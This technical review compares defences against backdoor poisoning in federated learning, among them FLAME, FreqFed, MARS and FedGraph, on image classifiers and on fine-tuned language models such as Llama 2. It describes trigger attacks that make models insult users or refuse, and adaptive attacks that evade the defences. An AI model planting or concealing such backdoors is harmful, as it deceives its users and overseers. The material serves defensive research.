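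Even within the limit, Krum is not guaranteed to choose an honest client. Zhang and colleagues note that Krum and the median guarantee only a maximum distance between the chosen result and the true average of the honest updates. A small but well-aimed backdoor can lie within that distance. If Krum chooses a poisoned update, that update enters the model undiluted, so with $\beta$ = 1.2 the global model receives 1.2$b$ in one round, compared with 0.48$b$ from four attackers under FedAvg.

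### FLAME

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of backdoored model. Some differ from honest models in direction, some in length and some hardly at all, because the attacker has trained them to stay close. FLAME has a step for each:

1. Compute the cosine distance between every pair of clients.
2. Cluster the clients by these distances and drop everyone outside the main cluster.
3. Find the median length $S$ of all the updates, including those just dropped.
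4. Clip the accepted updates to $S$ and average them with equal weights.
5. Add noise with standard deviation $\lambda S$ to every weight.

The weights are equal because a malicious client could otherwise increase its weight by claiming to have a huge dataset. FLAME clusters with HDBSCAN, which groups points that lie close together, determines the number of clusters automatically and labels the remaining points as outliers. FLAME sets the minimum cluster size at $N/2+1$, which is six clients out of ten, so there can be at most one cluster.

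Nguyen and colleagues prefer this approach to older methods that always split the clients into two groups and drop the smaller one. Those methods discard honest updates even when nobody is attacking. They can also fail when an attacker plants several backdoors at once, because one malicious group may differ so much from all the other clients that the remaining malicious groups get grouped with the honest clients.

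FLAME needs a majority of clients to be honest, both for its clustering and for its clipping bound. With an honest majority, the median update length cannot exceed the length of the longest honest update, whatever the attackers send. But a single attacker could gain a majority by creating many clients. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a Sybil attack. Sybil attacks are harder in a federation that vets its members.

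Nguyen and colleagues intend the clustering step to remove only the updates that would do the most harm, leaving the rest to clipping and noise. Their mathematical argument for the choice of noise level covers only linear models. For deep networks, they rely on experiments, and they say that a proof is still an open problem even in centralised training.

The result also depends on which vectors the server compares. The algorithm of Nguyen and colleagues takes the cosine between complete local models, which share the previous global model as a large common part. For example, if the global model is (10, 0) and two clients send the models (10, 1) and (10, −1), their updates point in opposite directions and have a similarity of −1, but the models have a similarity of 0.98. Nguyen and colleagues argue that an attacker gains nothing against the clustering by scaling an update, because this does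 not change the update's angle, but scaling can change the angle of the complete model. With LoRA, the server could likewise compare either the adapters or the changes to them, and this choice could affect the result.

### FreqFed

FreqFed also clusters clients by cosine distance but first transforms their weights. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) expresses a list of numbers as a sum of waves. The list 1, 1, 1, 1 consists entirely of the lowest frequency, while 1, −1, 1, −1 consists mainly of the highest. For a matrix $W$ with $P$ rows and $Q$ columns, the strength of the wave with frequencies $k$ and $l$ is, up to a constant,

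$$V(k,l)=\sum_{p=0}^{P-1}\sum_{q=0}^{Q-1}W(p,q)\,\cos\frac{k\pi(2p+1)}{2P}\,\cos\frac{l\pi(2q+1)}{2Q}$$

The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Apply the DCT to each client's weights.
2. Keep only the low frequencies, those with $k+l$ no greater than half the side of the matrix.
3. Compute the cosine distances between the clients' low-frequency values and cluster them with HDBSCAN.
4. Average the models in the largest cluster, with equal weights, and drop the rest.

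For a large square matrix, step 2 keeps about an eighth of the values. This filter is the only difference between FreqFed and ordinary clustering by direction. A properly normalised DCT rotates the weights, which preserves all angles, so a server that kept every frequency would compute the same distances as without the transform. FreqFed can therefore improve on clustering by direction only if the low frequencies separate malicious from honest clients better than the full set of weights does. Fereidooni and colleagues describe the filter for square matrices, so anyone who uses FreqFed on LoRA matrices, which are long and thin, has to decide how to adapt the filter.

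FreqFed assumes that fewer than half the clients are malicious, but its algorithm accepts the largest cluster even if it isn't a majority. Suppose the six honest clients split into two groups of three because they hold different kinds of text, and the four attackers form one group. If HDBSCAN allows clusters that small, the attackers' group is the largest, and the server averages only the four malicious models. Fereidooni and colleagues considered such an attack, in which all malicious clients send nearly identical models. In their tests on an image classifier, the honest models stayed together even when the clients' data were very different. They suggest that honest clients all strengthen the same task and so move in a common direction, which in the terms above means that $G$ was large compared with $H$.

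FreqFed has no clipping or noise to weaken an attacker that gets through. Without them, the whole defence depends on choosing the right cluster.

### A worked example with ten clients

This example uses invented numbers and a simpler rule than HDBSCAN. Four clients are malicious and six are honest. The server starts with each client in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. It accepts the first group to reach six members and drops all other clients.

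In both versions of the example, the squared length of the common component is $G$ = 4 and that of the backdoor is $B$ = 2. Only the individual components differ. In the spread-out version, they have a squared length of 3.3 and 3.5 for two of the honest clients, 4 for the other four, and 1 for the attackers. In the compact version, it is 0.5 for every honest client and 0.125 for the attackers. The formulas above then give these cosine similarities:

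| Pair of clients | Honest updates spread out | Honest updates compact |
|---|---|---|
| Two malicious | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| One honest, one malicious | 0.53 to 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Two honest | 0.50 to 0.54 | 0.89 |

When the honest updates are spread out, the four attackers join first, at a similarity of 0.86. Each honest client is slightly more similar to the attackers than to any other honest client, so one joins the attackers' group at 0.56 and another at 0.55. The group now has six members, and the server accepts it. This lets in all four attackers and rejects four of the six honest clients, for a TPR of 0% and an FPR of 67%. In some of Chen and colleagues' tests on language models, FLAME and FreqFed came close to these rates.

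When the honest updates are compact, the attackers again join first, at 0.98, but they remain a group of four. The six honest clients join one another at 0.89, before any of them would join an attacker at 0.76. The server therefore accepts all six honest clients and no attackers (TPR 100%, FPR 0%).

The next table shows how much of $b$ enters the global model in one round if the attackers scale their updates by 1.2. Krum uses $f$ = 3, the highest value its guarantee allows.

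| Rule | Honest updates spread out | Honest updates compact |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Clipping to the median length | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| First group of six | 0.80 | 0 |
| Krum | 1.20 | 0 |

In the spread-out version, both rules that select clients do worse than no defence, because they discard honest updates that would have diluted the backdoor. Krum also chooses an attacker there even when only three of the ten clients are malicious, which is within its limit. Clipping is never as good as a correct selection, but it does no worse than no defence.

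The attackers' updates point in a similar direction. This exposes them when the honest clients' updates form a tighter majority elsewhere. If the honest updates are scattered, however, the attackers' updates form the densest group, and a defence that searches for a dense majority builds it around them.

This complicates the theory of Fenaux and colleagues, who sort backdoor attacks by the expected distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. They argue that outlier detection and robust aggregation work when this distance is large, and that fine-tuning on clean data can remove the backdoor when it is small. They recommend that the server use both defences, with a clean dataset perhaps 1% to 4% the size of the training data. They point out that any rule that lets the model learn at all must let through a sufficiently small malicious change. But the distance between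 the averages is about 1.41 before scaling in both versions of the example, and the results are opposite. The distance is a useful guide to detection only when it is large compared with the honest clients' own spread.

Some defences penalise updates that closely resemble each other. FoolsGold, which Fereidooni and colleagues summarise, gives a client less weight the more its update resembles another client's. It relies on the assumption that honest clients' updates differ markedly and malicious ones are alike. FoolsGold would reduce the attackers' weight most when honest updates are spread out, but would penalise honest clients too if their updates were close together. A lone attacker also has no other malicious client to resemble.

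Federated fine-tuning of language models can produce both patterns. Chen and colleagues linked two clients whenever their updates had a cosine similarity above 0.8, and they show the links for two runs with four malicious clients out of ten. In both runs, the four attackers were all linked to one another and to no one else. The honest clients were all linked to one another in one run and had no links in the other. A server that runs FLAME or FreqFed doesn't know in advance which pattern will occur.

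## Experiments on image classifiers and small text models

FLAME and FreqFed earned their reputation in experiments on image classifiers and other small models. Nguyen and colleagues presented FLAME at the USENIX Security conference in 2022. They tested it on image classification, next-word prediction and intrusion detection in networks of smart devices, and reported that it removed backdoors with little loss of accuracy. Fereidooni and colleagues reported similar results for FreqFed at the NDSS conference in 2024.

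Other groups have since retested FLAME, usually to compare it with their own defence. Groups proposing a new defence have little reason to tune an old one carefully, so their poor results for FLAME are not neutral evidence either. The retests still show which conditions affect how well FLAME works.

### BadNets with one malicious client in ten

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FedBAP*, tested BadNets and two newer attacks on image classifiers. Their federation had 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and the server picked ten clients at random in each of 200 rounds. They trained two standard networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Besides FedAvg, Krum and FLAME, they compared five methods:

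- Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the lowest Krum scores instead of keeping only one.
- FLTrust has the server train on a small clean dataset of its own and gives more weight to clients whose updates agree with the result.
- RLR (robust learning rate) reverses the change to any weight if too few clients agree on its direction.
- FLIP has the clients reconstruct likely triggers and train on images that contain them, with the correct labels.
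- FedBAP, the new defence, also trains on reconstructed triggers.

The table gives the average ASR over the last 20 rounds, with accuracy on clean images in brackets. The last column shows A3FL, an attack that optimises its trigger during training.

| Defence | BadNets, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | BadNets, CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | BadNets, CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | A3FL, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
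| FedAvg | 97.9% (85.8%) | 60.2% (78.3%) | 98.5% (59.4%) | 100% |
| Krum | 1.3% (44.0%) | 49.2% (33.4%) | 1.2% (24.0%) | 10.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 56.1% (78.8%) | 22.2% (70.1%) | 4.2% (51.3%) | 99.7% |
| FLTrust | 88.6% (77.9%) | 8.7% (63.2%) | 64.4% (48.0%) | 100% |
| RLR | 70.3% (79.6%) | 38.3% (62.6%) | 93.0% (46.5%) | 97.6% |
| FLAME | 93.4% (78.0%) | 79.2% (64.7%) | 0.6% (49.1%) | 100% |
| FLIP | 4.4% (86.0%) | 2.5% (79.2%) | 5.9% (57.4%) | 100% |
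| FedBAP | 1.6% (90.0%) | 2.3% (87.2%) | 0.6% (63.1%) | 2.4% |

Only FLIP and FedBAP kept the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets below 10% in all three settings. Krum blocked BadNets in both ResNet-18 models, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by almost half because Krum uses only one client's update in each round. On VGG-19, the ASR of BadNets under Krum averaged 49% and peaked at 100%, as one would expect when a poisoned update, once selected, isn't averaged with clean ones.

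FLAME failed on CIFAR-10. On VGG-19, the ASR was higher with FLAME than with no defence. This can happen when a defence keeps the attackers and drops honest clients, but the paper gives no TPR or FPR, so the cause is uncertain. With FedAvg on ResNet-18, attackers who supplied about a tenth of the updates reached an ASR of 98%, so a defence that excludes them in most rounds may still fail.

FLAME's result on CIFAR-100 is good, but the published table contains an error. It gives an average ASR of 0.56% over the last 20 rounds and a peak of 49.07%. Both cannot be right, because a single round at that peak would raise the average to at least 2.45%. The peak is identical to FLAME's clean accuracy and is probably a copying mistake, in which case the average may be correct.

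Resistance to BadNets did not predict resistance to A3FL. FLIP held BadNets to 4.4% on ResNet-18 and let A3FL reach 100%.

FedBAP works in four steps, starting halfway through training:

1. Each client searches for the smallest patch that makes the global model predict a given class. If the model has a backdoor, a much smaller patch is enough for the attacker's class than for any other.
2. The server averages the patch positions that the clients found.
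3. Each client fills the patch with a pattern that disturbs the network as much as possible, puts it on some of its own images and trains on them with the correct labels.
4. The server strengthens this training whenever its effect fades.

The pattern in the third step hardly matters, since using a random one raised the ASR only from 1.6% to 2.3%. Removing the fourth step raised it to 97%. FedBAP stops the backdoor but does not identify the clients that planted it. It also relies on the trigger occupying a fixed place in the image, whereas a trigger word such as "BadMagic" can appear anywhere in an instruction and a trigger topic has no position.

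### More attackers and random selection

The *FedBAP* experiments also raised the malicious share on CIFAR-10 from 10% to 40%. Most defences became much weaker, while FedBAP kept BadNets below 3%. It kept the two newer attacks below 6%, but only after the researchers strengthened the defence by a different amount for each attack. A defender who does not know which attack to expect could not do this.

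Random client selection probably explains part of the decline. FLAME assumes that most clients in each round are honest. When 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random, about 36% of rounds include at least five attackers, so honest clients have no majority. When only 10% of clients are malicious, about a third of rounds include no attackers.

*BackFed* (2025), a benchmark that runs many attacks and defences under common settings, found that several popular methods performed worse than their original papers reported. It recommends selecting from a large pool of clients and using a small step size on the server. A smaller step reduces the effect of a poisoned update in one round, but it also slows learning from honest clients, and an attacker who takes part often can still make progress.

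### Four attackers in twenty

In *MARS*, Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025) used a federation of 100 clients, 20 of them attackers. Each round included exactly four attackers among the 20 selected clients, so the number of attackers didn't vary by chance. They didn't test BadNets under that name. Their simplest attack was model replacement, which plants a trigger through poisoned data and scales up the update. The other two, CerP and 3DFed, also make malicious updates look more like honest ones.

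The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 with moderately uneven data (α = 0.9). A model without a backdoor scores about 9% here because of the way Wan and colleagues count successes, so figures near 10% mean the attack failed.

| Defence | Model replacement | CerP | 3DFed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 99.7% | 93.7% | 96.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 9.7% | 10.0% | 97.3% |
| FLAME | 8.7% | 10.6% | 97.5% |
| FoolsGold | 9.7% | 91.0% | 96.3% |
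| MARS | 9.4% | 10.0% | 9.9% |

Against model replacement, FLAME caught every attacker but also dropped five of the 16 honest clients, an FPR of 31%. It therefore accepted 11 clients, the smallest cluster its rule allows out of 20. Dropping the honest clients had little effect on clean accuracy, which was 84.9%, compared with 85.2% for MARS, which dropped none.

Against 3DFed, FLAME again accepted about 11 clients per round, but an average of 3.9 were malicious, which raised the attackers' share of the averaged update from 20% to about 35%. Multi-Krum dropped four honest clients per round and no malicious ones, which raised the attackers' share to 25%. The worked example with ten clients uses invented numbers to show the same failure.

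Wan and colleagues repeated the 3DFed test with four splits of the data. A lower α means the clients' data differ more, and the researchers treat α = 10 as IID.

| α | FedAvg | Multi-Krum | FLAME | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 9.4% |
| 0.5 | 98.4% | 96.4% | 96.7% | 9.9% |
| 0.9 | 96.8% | 97.3% | 97.5% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 95.7% | 98.5% | 9.7% | 9.5% |

The FLAME defence stopped the 3DFed attack only when the clients' data were nearly alike. In one federation that Wan and colleagues examined, the updates from one pair of honest clients had a cosine similarity of 0.77, and those from another pair −0.54. When honest updates vary this much, a malicious one may not stand out.

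The results also depended on the dataset. At α = 0.9, FLAME failed to stop 3DFed on CIFAR-10 and MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), but stopped it on CIFAR-100. The *FedBAP* experiments with BadNets show the same difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Neither paper explains this difference or retests FreqFed.

The two papers also measure the unevenness of clients' data differently. The *FedBAP* paper calls its split "IID" when the "concentration parameter" is 1.0 and "non-IID" when it is 0.9. If this is the parameter of a Dirichlet distribution, as the name suggests, clients' data are still quite uneven at 1.0, and the two settings are almost the same.

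### How MARS finds the attackers

MARS examines the neurons of each client's model instead of comparing whole updates:

1. For each neuron, calculate how strongly its output can change when its input changes. This requires only the weights.
2. Keep the highest 5% of these scores in every layer.
3. Split the clients into two groups by comparing the distributions of their scores.
4. Drop the group with the higher scores, unless the two groups are so close that there is probably no attack.

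The third step uses the Wasserstein distance, which in effect sorts two lists of scores before comparing them, so it doesn't matter if the backdoor occupies different neurons in different clients' models. With cosine distance instead, MARS caught only about a third of the CerP attackers and dropped more than half of the honest clients.

MARS doesn't need an honest majority because it drops the group with the higher scores rather than the smaller group. Wan and colleagues report a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0% against 3DFed even when 95% of the clients were malicious.

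The MARS score comes from a theorem that only gives an upper limit on how much a trigger can affect a neuron. The theorem doesn't prove that backdoored neurons have high scores, so the evidence for MARS is experimental. In one experiment, the attackers knew how MARS worked and adapted to it. In the stronger versions of this attack, MARS accepted every attacker and rejected at least 97% of the honest clients. The resulting model had an ASR of 100% and an accuracy of 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. A variant of MARS that keeps the larger group of clients stopped these attacks, but it needs most clients to be honest, and MARS was meant to work without that assumption.

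Another experiment used a trigger that occurs naturally in the input, as VPI's topic triggers do. The attackers taught the model to label cars in front of vertically striped walls as birds, so they didn't have to add anything to the photographs. ASR was 80% with FedAvg and 0% with MARS. This is encouraging, but a striped wall is a much more uniform pattern than a topic of conversation.

### An attack success rate of 57% with no attack

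Wan and colleagues count a test input as a success if it contains the trigger and gets the attacker's label, even if it already belonged to the target class. If the target is "bird", a photograph of a bird with the trigger counts as a success when the model correctly labels it a bird.

Let $\pi$ be the share of test inputs that belong to the target class, and $r$ the share of these that the model labels correctly when the trigger is present. Let $s$ be the share of all other triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, which is the number that matters. The reported rate is then

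$$\text{ASR}_{\text{reported}}=\pi r+(1-\pi)s$$

Suppose a model with no backdoor sorts images into ten classes of equal size with 85% accuracy, and its errors are spread evenly. Then $\pi$ = 0.1, $r$ = 0.85 and $s$ = 0.15/9, or about 0.017. The reported ASR is 0.085 + 0.015 = 10%, although the model assigns only 1.7% of the images from the other nine classes to the target class.

The problem is worse with fewer classes. If an attack on a balanced two-class test set changes the label of only 20% of the inputs outside the target class, and the model labels all the others correctly, the reported ASR is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60%.

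Wan and colleagues acknowledge this effect in an appendix, and for some datasets they give the ASR of an unattacked model. The attack on the two image datasets is model replacement. The last dataset, IMDB, consists of film reviews that each have one of two labels, and the model is an LSTM, which is older and much smaller than today's language models. The paper doesn't name the attack used on IMDB.

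| Test data | Classes | No attack | Attack with FedAvg | Attack with MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1,000 | 0.08% | 98.5% | 0.12% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10 | 9.3% | 99.7% | 9.4% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 56.9% | 100% | 57.9% |

The 57.9% rate is only one percentage point above the rate with no attack, so it does not show that the defence failed. MARS also caught every attacker in the IMDB test and dropped no honest clients.

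This way of counting makes a good defence look worse than it is, so it doesn't account for the success of MARS, but it does make results from different papers hard to compare. The *FedBAP* paper counts triggered images that the model "misclassified" as the target, and its lowest rates on CIFAR-10 are below 2%, so it presumably leaves out images of the target class. The defences behind its 1.6% and the 9.4% for MARS may be equally thorough.

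Two simple remedies are to compute the attack success rate (ASR) only on inputs from outside the target class and to measure it without malicious clients as well. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) does the first, and *Federated Art Chase* (2026) does both for its backdoor attack.

The backdoor in *Federated Art Chase* was much weaker than BadNets in the *FedBAP* experiments. With FedAvg and a malicious share of 10%, its ASR was only 0.7%. At 30%, when 6.8% of all training images contained the trigger, the ASR was 21.9%, and FLTrust reduced it to 1.8%. BadNets reached an ASR of 98% with a malicious share of 10%, and FLTrust reduced that only to 89%. The malicious share alone is evidently a poor predictor of how strong an attack is or whether a defence will hold.

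### Small triggers and repeated runs

Krum did well in a recent test with triggers similar to those in the original BadNets digit attack. *LiBRA* (2026) used two attackers and triggers of one and nine pixels, and counted the rounds, among the last ten of each run, in which each rule admitted at least one attacker. With either trigger, Krum and Multi-Krum admitted no attacker in 90 rounds. Bulyan, which repeats Krum's selection and then trims extreme values, admitted at least one in 24 rounds with the one-pixel trigger and in five with the nine-pixel trigger.

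A single run can be misleading, however. *PVBRF-ID* (2026) studies a federated system that looks for attacks in network traffic, where a successful backdoor makes hostile traffic pass as normal. It repeated the same backdoor experiment with Multi-Krum using ten random seeds, and the ASR was 100% in five runs and about 0% in the other five. (The paper gives the average as 40%, but this split implies about 50%.) Any one of these runs would have suggested either that Multi-Krum stops the attack or that it is useless. Wan and colleagues fixed their random seed, so many of their results could depend on it in the same way.

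*PVBRF-ID* also tests clipping and noise against an attacker who doesn't scale the update. Neither had any effect alone, and the ASR stayed at 99%. Using both with a limit on the length of the combined update lowered the ASR but worsened normal performance, which the paper measures with the F1 score. This score combines missed attacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Noise multiplier | ASR | F1 score on clean data |
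|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 0.689 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.680 |
| 2 | 9% | 0.615 |

The F1 score without the defence was 0.708. Raising the noise from the first level to the second removed most of the remaining backdoor with almost no loss of performance. The next increase lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by another six percentage points but reduced performance far more. The trimmed mean worked better against the same backdoor, with an average ASR of 5%.

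### Attackers who know the defence

In most of these tests, the attacker follows a fixed recipe and ignores the defence in use. Fenaux and colleagues instead tested attackers who know the server's defence and all its settings, and who see the honest clients' updates in each round before sending their own. The researchers attacked a ResNet-18 model trained on CIFAR-10 by 20 clients and averaged the results over three runs.

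Fenaux and colleagues also tested their proposed remedy, which is to fine-tune the global model on clean images after applying a defence such as FLAME. The server needs 2,000 clean images for this, which is 4% of the training data and slightly less than one client holds. The table shows how many malicious clients it took to break each defence alone and with this fine-tuning. They apparently count a defence as broken when the ASR exceeds 50%. They tried at most eight attackers, so "more than 8" means they never broke the defence, and the ASR beside it is the rate the attack still reached.

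| Defence | Attackers needed, defence alone | ASR | Attackers needed, with fine-tuning | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | More than 8 | 13.7% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | More than 8 | 26.9% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | More than 8 | 35.5% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.5% | 4 | 67.9% |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% | 2 | 84.7% |
| Median of means, repeated | 2 | 99.8% | 2 | 94.3% |
| Fine-tuning only | 1 | 87.5% | | |

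Multi-Metrics scores each model by three measures of its distance from the others and keeps the 30% with the best scores. Median of means splits the updates into random groups, averages each group, and takes the median of those averages. The repeated version does this ten times with different groups.

Six of the seven defences failed with one or two attackers among 20 clients. Krum failed with one, although its guarantee covers up to eight, so a backdoor evidently fits within the distance that the guarantee allows. FLAME failed only narrowly with two attackers, but with eight the attack success rate was 98.3%.

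These are worst-case results, because a malicious client in a real federation would not normally see the honest updates before sending its own. Fenaux and colleagues justify giving the attacker this access by analogy with cryptography, since a defence that survives such an attacker should also survive weaker ones. But Krum's failure against one fully informed attacker doesn't mean that one ordinary attacker would succeed. The paper's introduction says that the attacks break 13 defences, but Fenaux and colleagues tested only seven. They expect the other six, including MARS, to fail.

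### The case for combining defences

Fenaux and colleagues explain the failures with their theory that outlier detection and robust aggregation stop large malicious changes, while fine-tuning on clean data removes small ones. Fine-tuning could remove large changes too, but only by overwriting much of what the model learned from the clients. An attacker who faces only one kind of defence can make a change of the size that defence handles badly. If both kinds are used, a change small enough to get past outlier detection and robust aggregation may be weak enough for fine-tuning to remove.

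The experiments support this for three of the six combinations. With FLAME, Krum and Multi-Metrics, fine-tuning kept the ASR below 50% even with eight attackers. Fine-tuning helped norm clipping somewhat but hardly helped either version of median of means. All six combinations pair the two kinds of defence, so a server operator can't tell from the theory alone which ones will work.

The successful combinations also have drawbacks. With eight attackers, clean accuracy was 84.6% without a defence, 80.1% with FLAME alone and 74.9% with FLAME and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning after Multi-Metrics did not reduce accuracy, but 35.5% of triggered images still got the attacker's label. The server also needs clean data that resemble the clients' own, which may be hard for a federation of hospitals to provide.

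The three combinations also stayed effective on less even data. At α = 0.5, the ASR was between 12.6% and 37.9% with eight attackers. Uneven data made FLAME alone harder to break, requiring four attackers instead of the two needed with IID data, but made Multi-Metrics easier to break, requiring two instead of four. On MNIST, breaking FLAME took all eight attackers. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the smaller model used there leaves less room to hide a backdoor.

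They also tested ordinary BadNets on the three successful combinations, with eight malicious clients in 20 and no adaptation to the defence.

| Combination with fine-tuning | BadNets | Attackers who know the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Metrics | 3.1% | 35.5% |
| FLAME | 3.3% | 13.7% |
| Krum | 4.0% | 26.9% |

The three are almost equal against BadNets. The combination with Multi-Metrics is marginally the best there, but it is clearly the worst against attackers who know the defence. A low ASR for a fixed trigger therefore doesn't show how well a defence will perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

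## Experiments on large language models with malicious clients

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test of FLAME and FreqFed against BadNets and VPI in federated language models, using the fixed-string version of VPI. Both defences missed most of the malicious clients, while FedGraph, the paper's own defence, detected nearly all of them. Other 2026 papers also report near-perfect detection, but for their own new defences and under different conditions.

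### FLAME and FreqFed on Llama 2

In the main test, ten clients fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA, all taking part in every round. Four were malicious and trained the model to insult the user when the trigger appeared. The paper gives the training length as 20 rounds in one place and ten in another. A true positive rate (TPR) of 31.25% fits 20 rounds, since four attackers would send 80 malicious updates and 25 of them would be detected. The rates in the tests with fewer attackers all fit ten rounds.

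The table below adds the malicious clients' share of accepted updates, calculated from the TPR and FPR. The ASR in the table is the rate with the trigger. Without the trigger, the ASR was 0% in every case except BadNets under FLAME, where it was 5%.

| Attack | Defence | TPR | FPR | Malicious share of accepted updates | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | None (FedAvg) | | | 40% | 70.7% |
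| | FLAME | 7.5% | 60.8% | 61% | 77.0% |
| | FreqFed | 37.5% | 41.7% | 42% | 66.0% |
| | FedGraph | 95.0% | 1.7% | 3% | 0% |
| VPI | None (FedAvg) | | | 40% | 81.0% |
| | FLAME | 31.3% | 42.5% | 44% | 88.0% |
| | FreqFed | 5.0% | 60.8% | 62% | 88.9% |
| | FedGraph | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three defences accepted about six clients per round, but they accepted different ones. A rule that dropped four clients at random would have a TPR and an FPR of 40% each. FreqFed did about as well as this against BadNets, and FLAME did slightly worse against VPI. FLAME against BadNets and FreqFed against VPI did far worse than chance, because they accepted nearly all the attackers and rejected most of the honest clients. The same happened in the invented example with ten clients when the honest updates were spread out and the attackers formed the densest group.

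The three other attacks gave similar results. FreqFed flagged a single malicious update out of 80 in the CTBA runs, where the trigger consists of three strings. Over all five attacks, the average TPR was 23% for FreqFed and 19% for FLAME. (The paper prints 15.94% for FLAME, which does not match its own five figures.)

Chen and colleagues also tried other ways of handling the updates on the same task. RFA, which gives less weight to updates far from the rest, left an ASR of 47% for BadNets and 81% for VPI. Compressing the updates to a few dimensions before clustering them left ASRs of 65% and 66%, respectively. FLAME's noise step alone left 56% and 87%.

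### Different results on Mistral

On Mistral-7B, however, both older defences nearly eliminated the VPI attack that makes the model refuse requests. The table shows the ASR when the trigger is present.

| Defence | Insult, BadNets | Insult, VPI | Refusal, BadNets | Refusal, VPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 31.8% | 38.4% | 21.1% | 38.6% |
| FLAME | 22.1% | 17.7% | 43.7% | 5.5% |
| FreqFed | 25.3% | 30.6% | 23.6% | 1.0% |
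| FedGraph | 2.3% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

FLAME cut the refusal rate for VPI from 38.6% to 5.5% but doubled it for BadNets. The paper gives detection rates only for the insult task on Llama 2, so it is unclear whether FLAME excluded the VPI attackers on Mistral or the attack happened to fail in that run. Results for the other triggers vary just as much. For example, the refusal rate for MTBA rose from 22% to 84% with FreqFed.

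The refusal results for Qwen2.5-7B, the third model, need more caution. FLAME's ASR is 1.4 to 1.6 percentage points below FedAvg's for all five attacks, which is oddly regular compared with the variation on Mistral. Some rates, such as 0.75%, could not come from a single run on 100 test prompts. They might be averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't mention repeated runs.

Jailbreaks are a poor test of these defences, because the VPI trigger had as little effect on Llama 2 as the BadNets trigger. Under FedAvg, the ASR was 40% without the VPI trigger and 43% with it. FedGraph reduced both to about 1% or less, so it evidently blocked the training that had made the model more willing to answer harmful requests with or without the trigger.

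### How FedGraph separates the clients

FedGraph starts from the same cosine similarities as other defences but clusters the clients by their place in a graph:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of updates, and link two clients if it is above 0.8.
2. Describe each client by three numbers. Its degree is the number of clients it has links to. Its betweenness measures how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. Its closeness is one divided by the sum of its distances to the others.
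3. Cluster these three-number descriptions with HDBSCAN, with a minimum cluster size of six for ten clients.
4. Drop the outliers and average the remaining updates, giving more weight to clients that belong more clearly to the cluster.

The paper gives these numbers for two rounds, one for each of the link patterns described earlier. In the round where the honest clients have no links, each honest client has the description (0, 0, 0), while each attacker has a degree of 3 and a closeness of about 0.34. In the other round, the honest clients have a degree of 5 and a closeness of about 0.65, and the attackers again have a degree of 3.

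FedGraph works in both cases because the honest clients have the same position in the graph, whether or not their updates are similar. In the spread-out version of the invented ten-client example, the six honest updates are far apart in the original space, where FLAME and FreqFed search for a dense group. FedGraph's descriptions of them are all the same point, (0, 0, 0), so they form a cluster, while the four attackers are too few to form one. The same threshold of 0.8 would expose the attackers in both the spread-out and the compact version.

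Chen and colleagues say FedGraph works because malicious updates are consistent and honest ones are diverse. This explanation fits only the first of the two rounds the paper shows. In the second, the honest clients are the larger and better-connected group, and FedGraph detects the attackers because they have fewer links.

Betweenness is zero for all ten clients in both printed rounds, so it contributes nothing there. But removing it reduced the average TPR from 95.5% to 84.5%, while removing either of the other two measures reduced it only to about 91%. Other rounds must have produced graphs in which some clients connected groups that had no direct links to each other.

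The choice of threshold had a moderate effect on detection. Between 0.70 and 0.90, the average TPR ranged from 85% to 96% and the FPR from 8% down to 2%. In a timing test with 50 clients, FedGraph lengthened each round by about 20%, though the test used only two local training steps per round.

### Fewer attackers and less poison

Four malicious clients in ten is a severe setting, close to the majority at which most defences no longer apply. It is also the only setting in which the paper compares FedGraph with FLAME and FreqFed. Chen and colleagues also tested FedGraph and FedAvg with fewer attackers on the insult task. The last two columns give the ASR with the trigger.

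| Attack | Malicious clients | TPR | FPR | ASR, FedAvg | ASR, FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1 | 30.0% | 11.1% | 13.3% | 0% |
| | 2 | 80.0% | 12.5% | 15.3% | 0% |
| | 3 | 76.7% | 4.3% | 72.6% | 0% |
| | 4 | 95.0% | 1.7% | 70.7% | 0% |
| VPI | 1 | 30.0% | 13.3% | 0% | 1.0% |
| | 2 | 90.0% | 2.5% | 36.0% | 0% |
| | 3 | 76.7% | 5.7% | 3.8% | 0% |
| | 4 | 100% | 0% | 81.0% | 0% |

FedGraph flagged a lone attacker in only three of ten rounds, which follows from its design. A lone attacker has no other attacker to resemble, so if the honest clients have no links either, every client has the same description, (0, 0, 0). The attacker stands out only when the honest clients are linked to one another but not to the attacker.

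The 0% attack success rate for a single BadNets attacker is weak evidence that FedGraph works, since the attack reached only 13% without any defence. The VPI success rate without a defence was 36% with two attackers, 4% with three and 81% with four. More attackers should not make the attack weaker, so chance probably has a large effect on single runs.

With three attackers, FedGraph failed against Sleeper, whose trigger is "Current year: 2024". FedGraph's true positive rate was 17%, and the attack success rate was 34%, compared with 31% under FedAvg.

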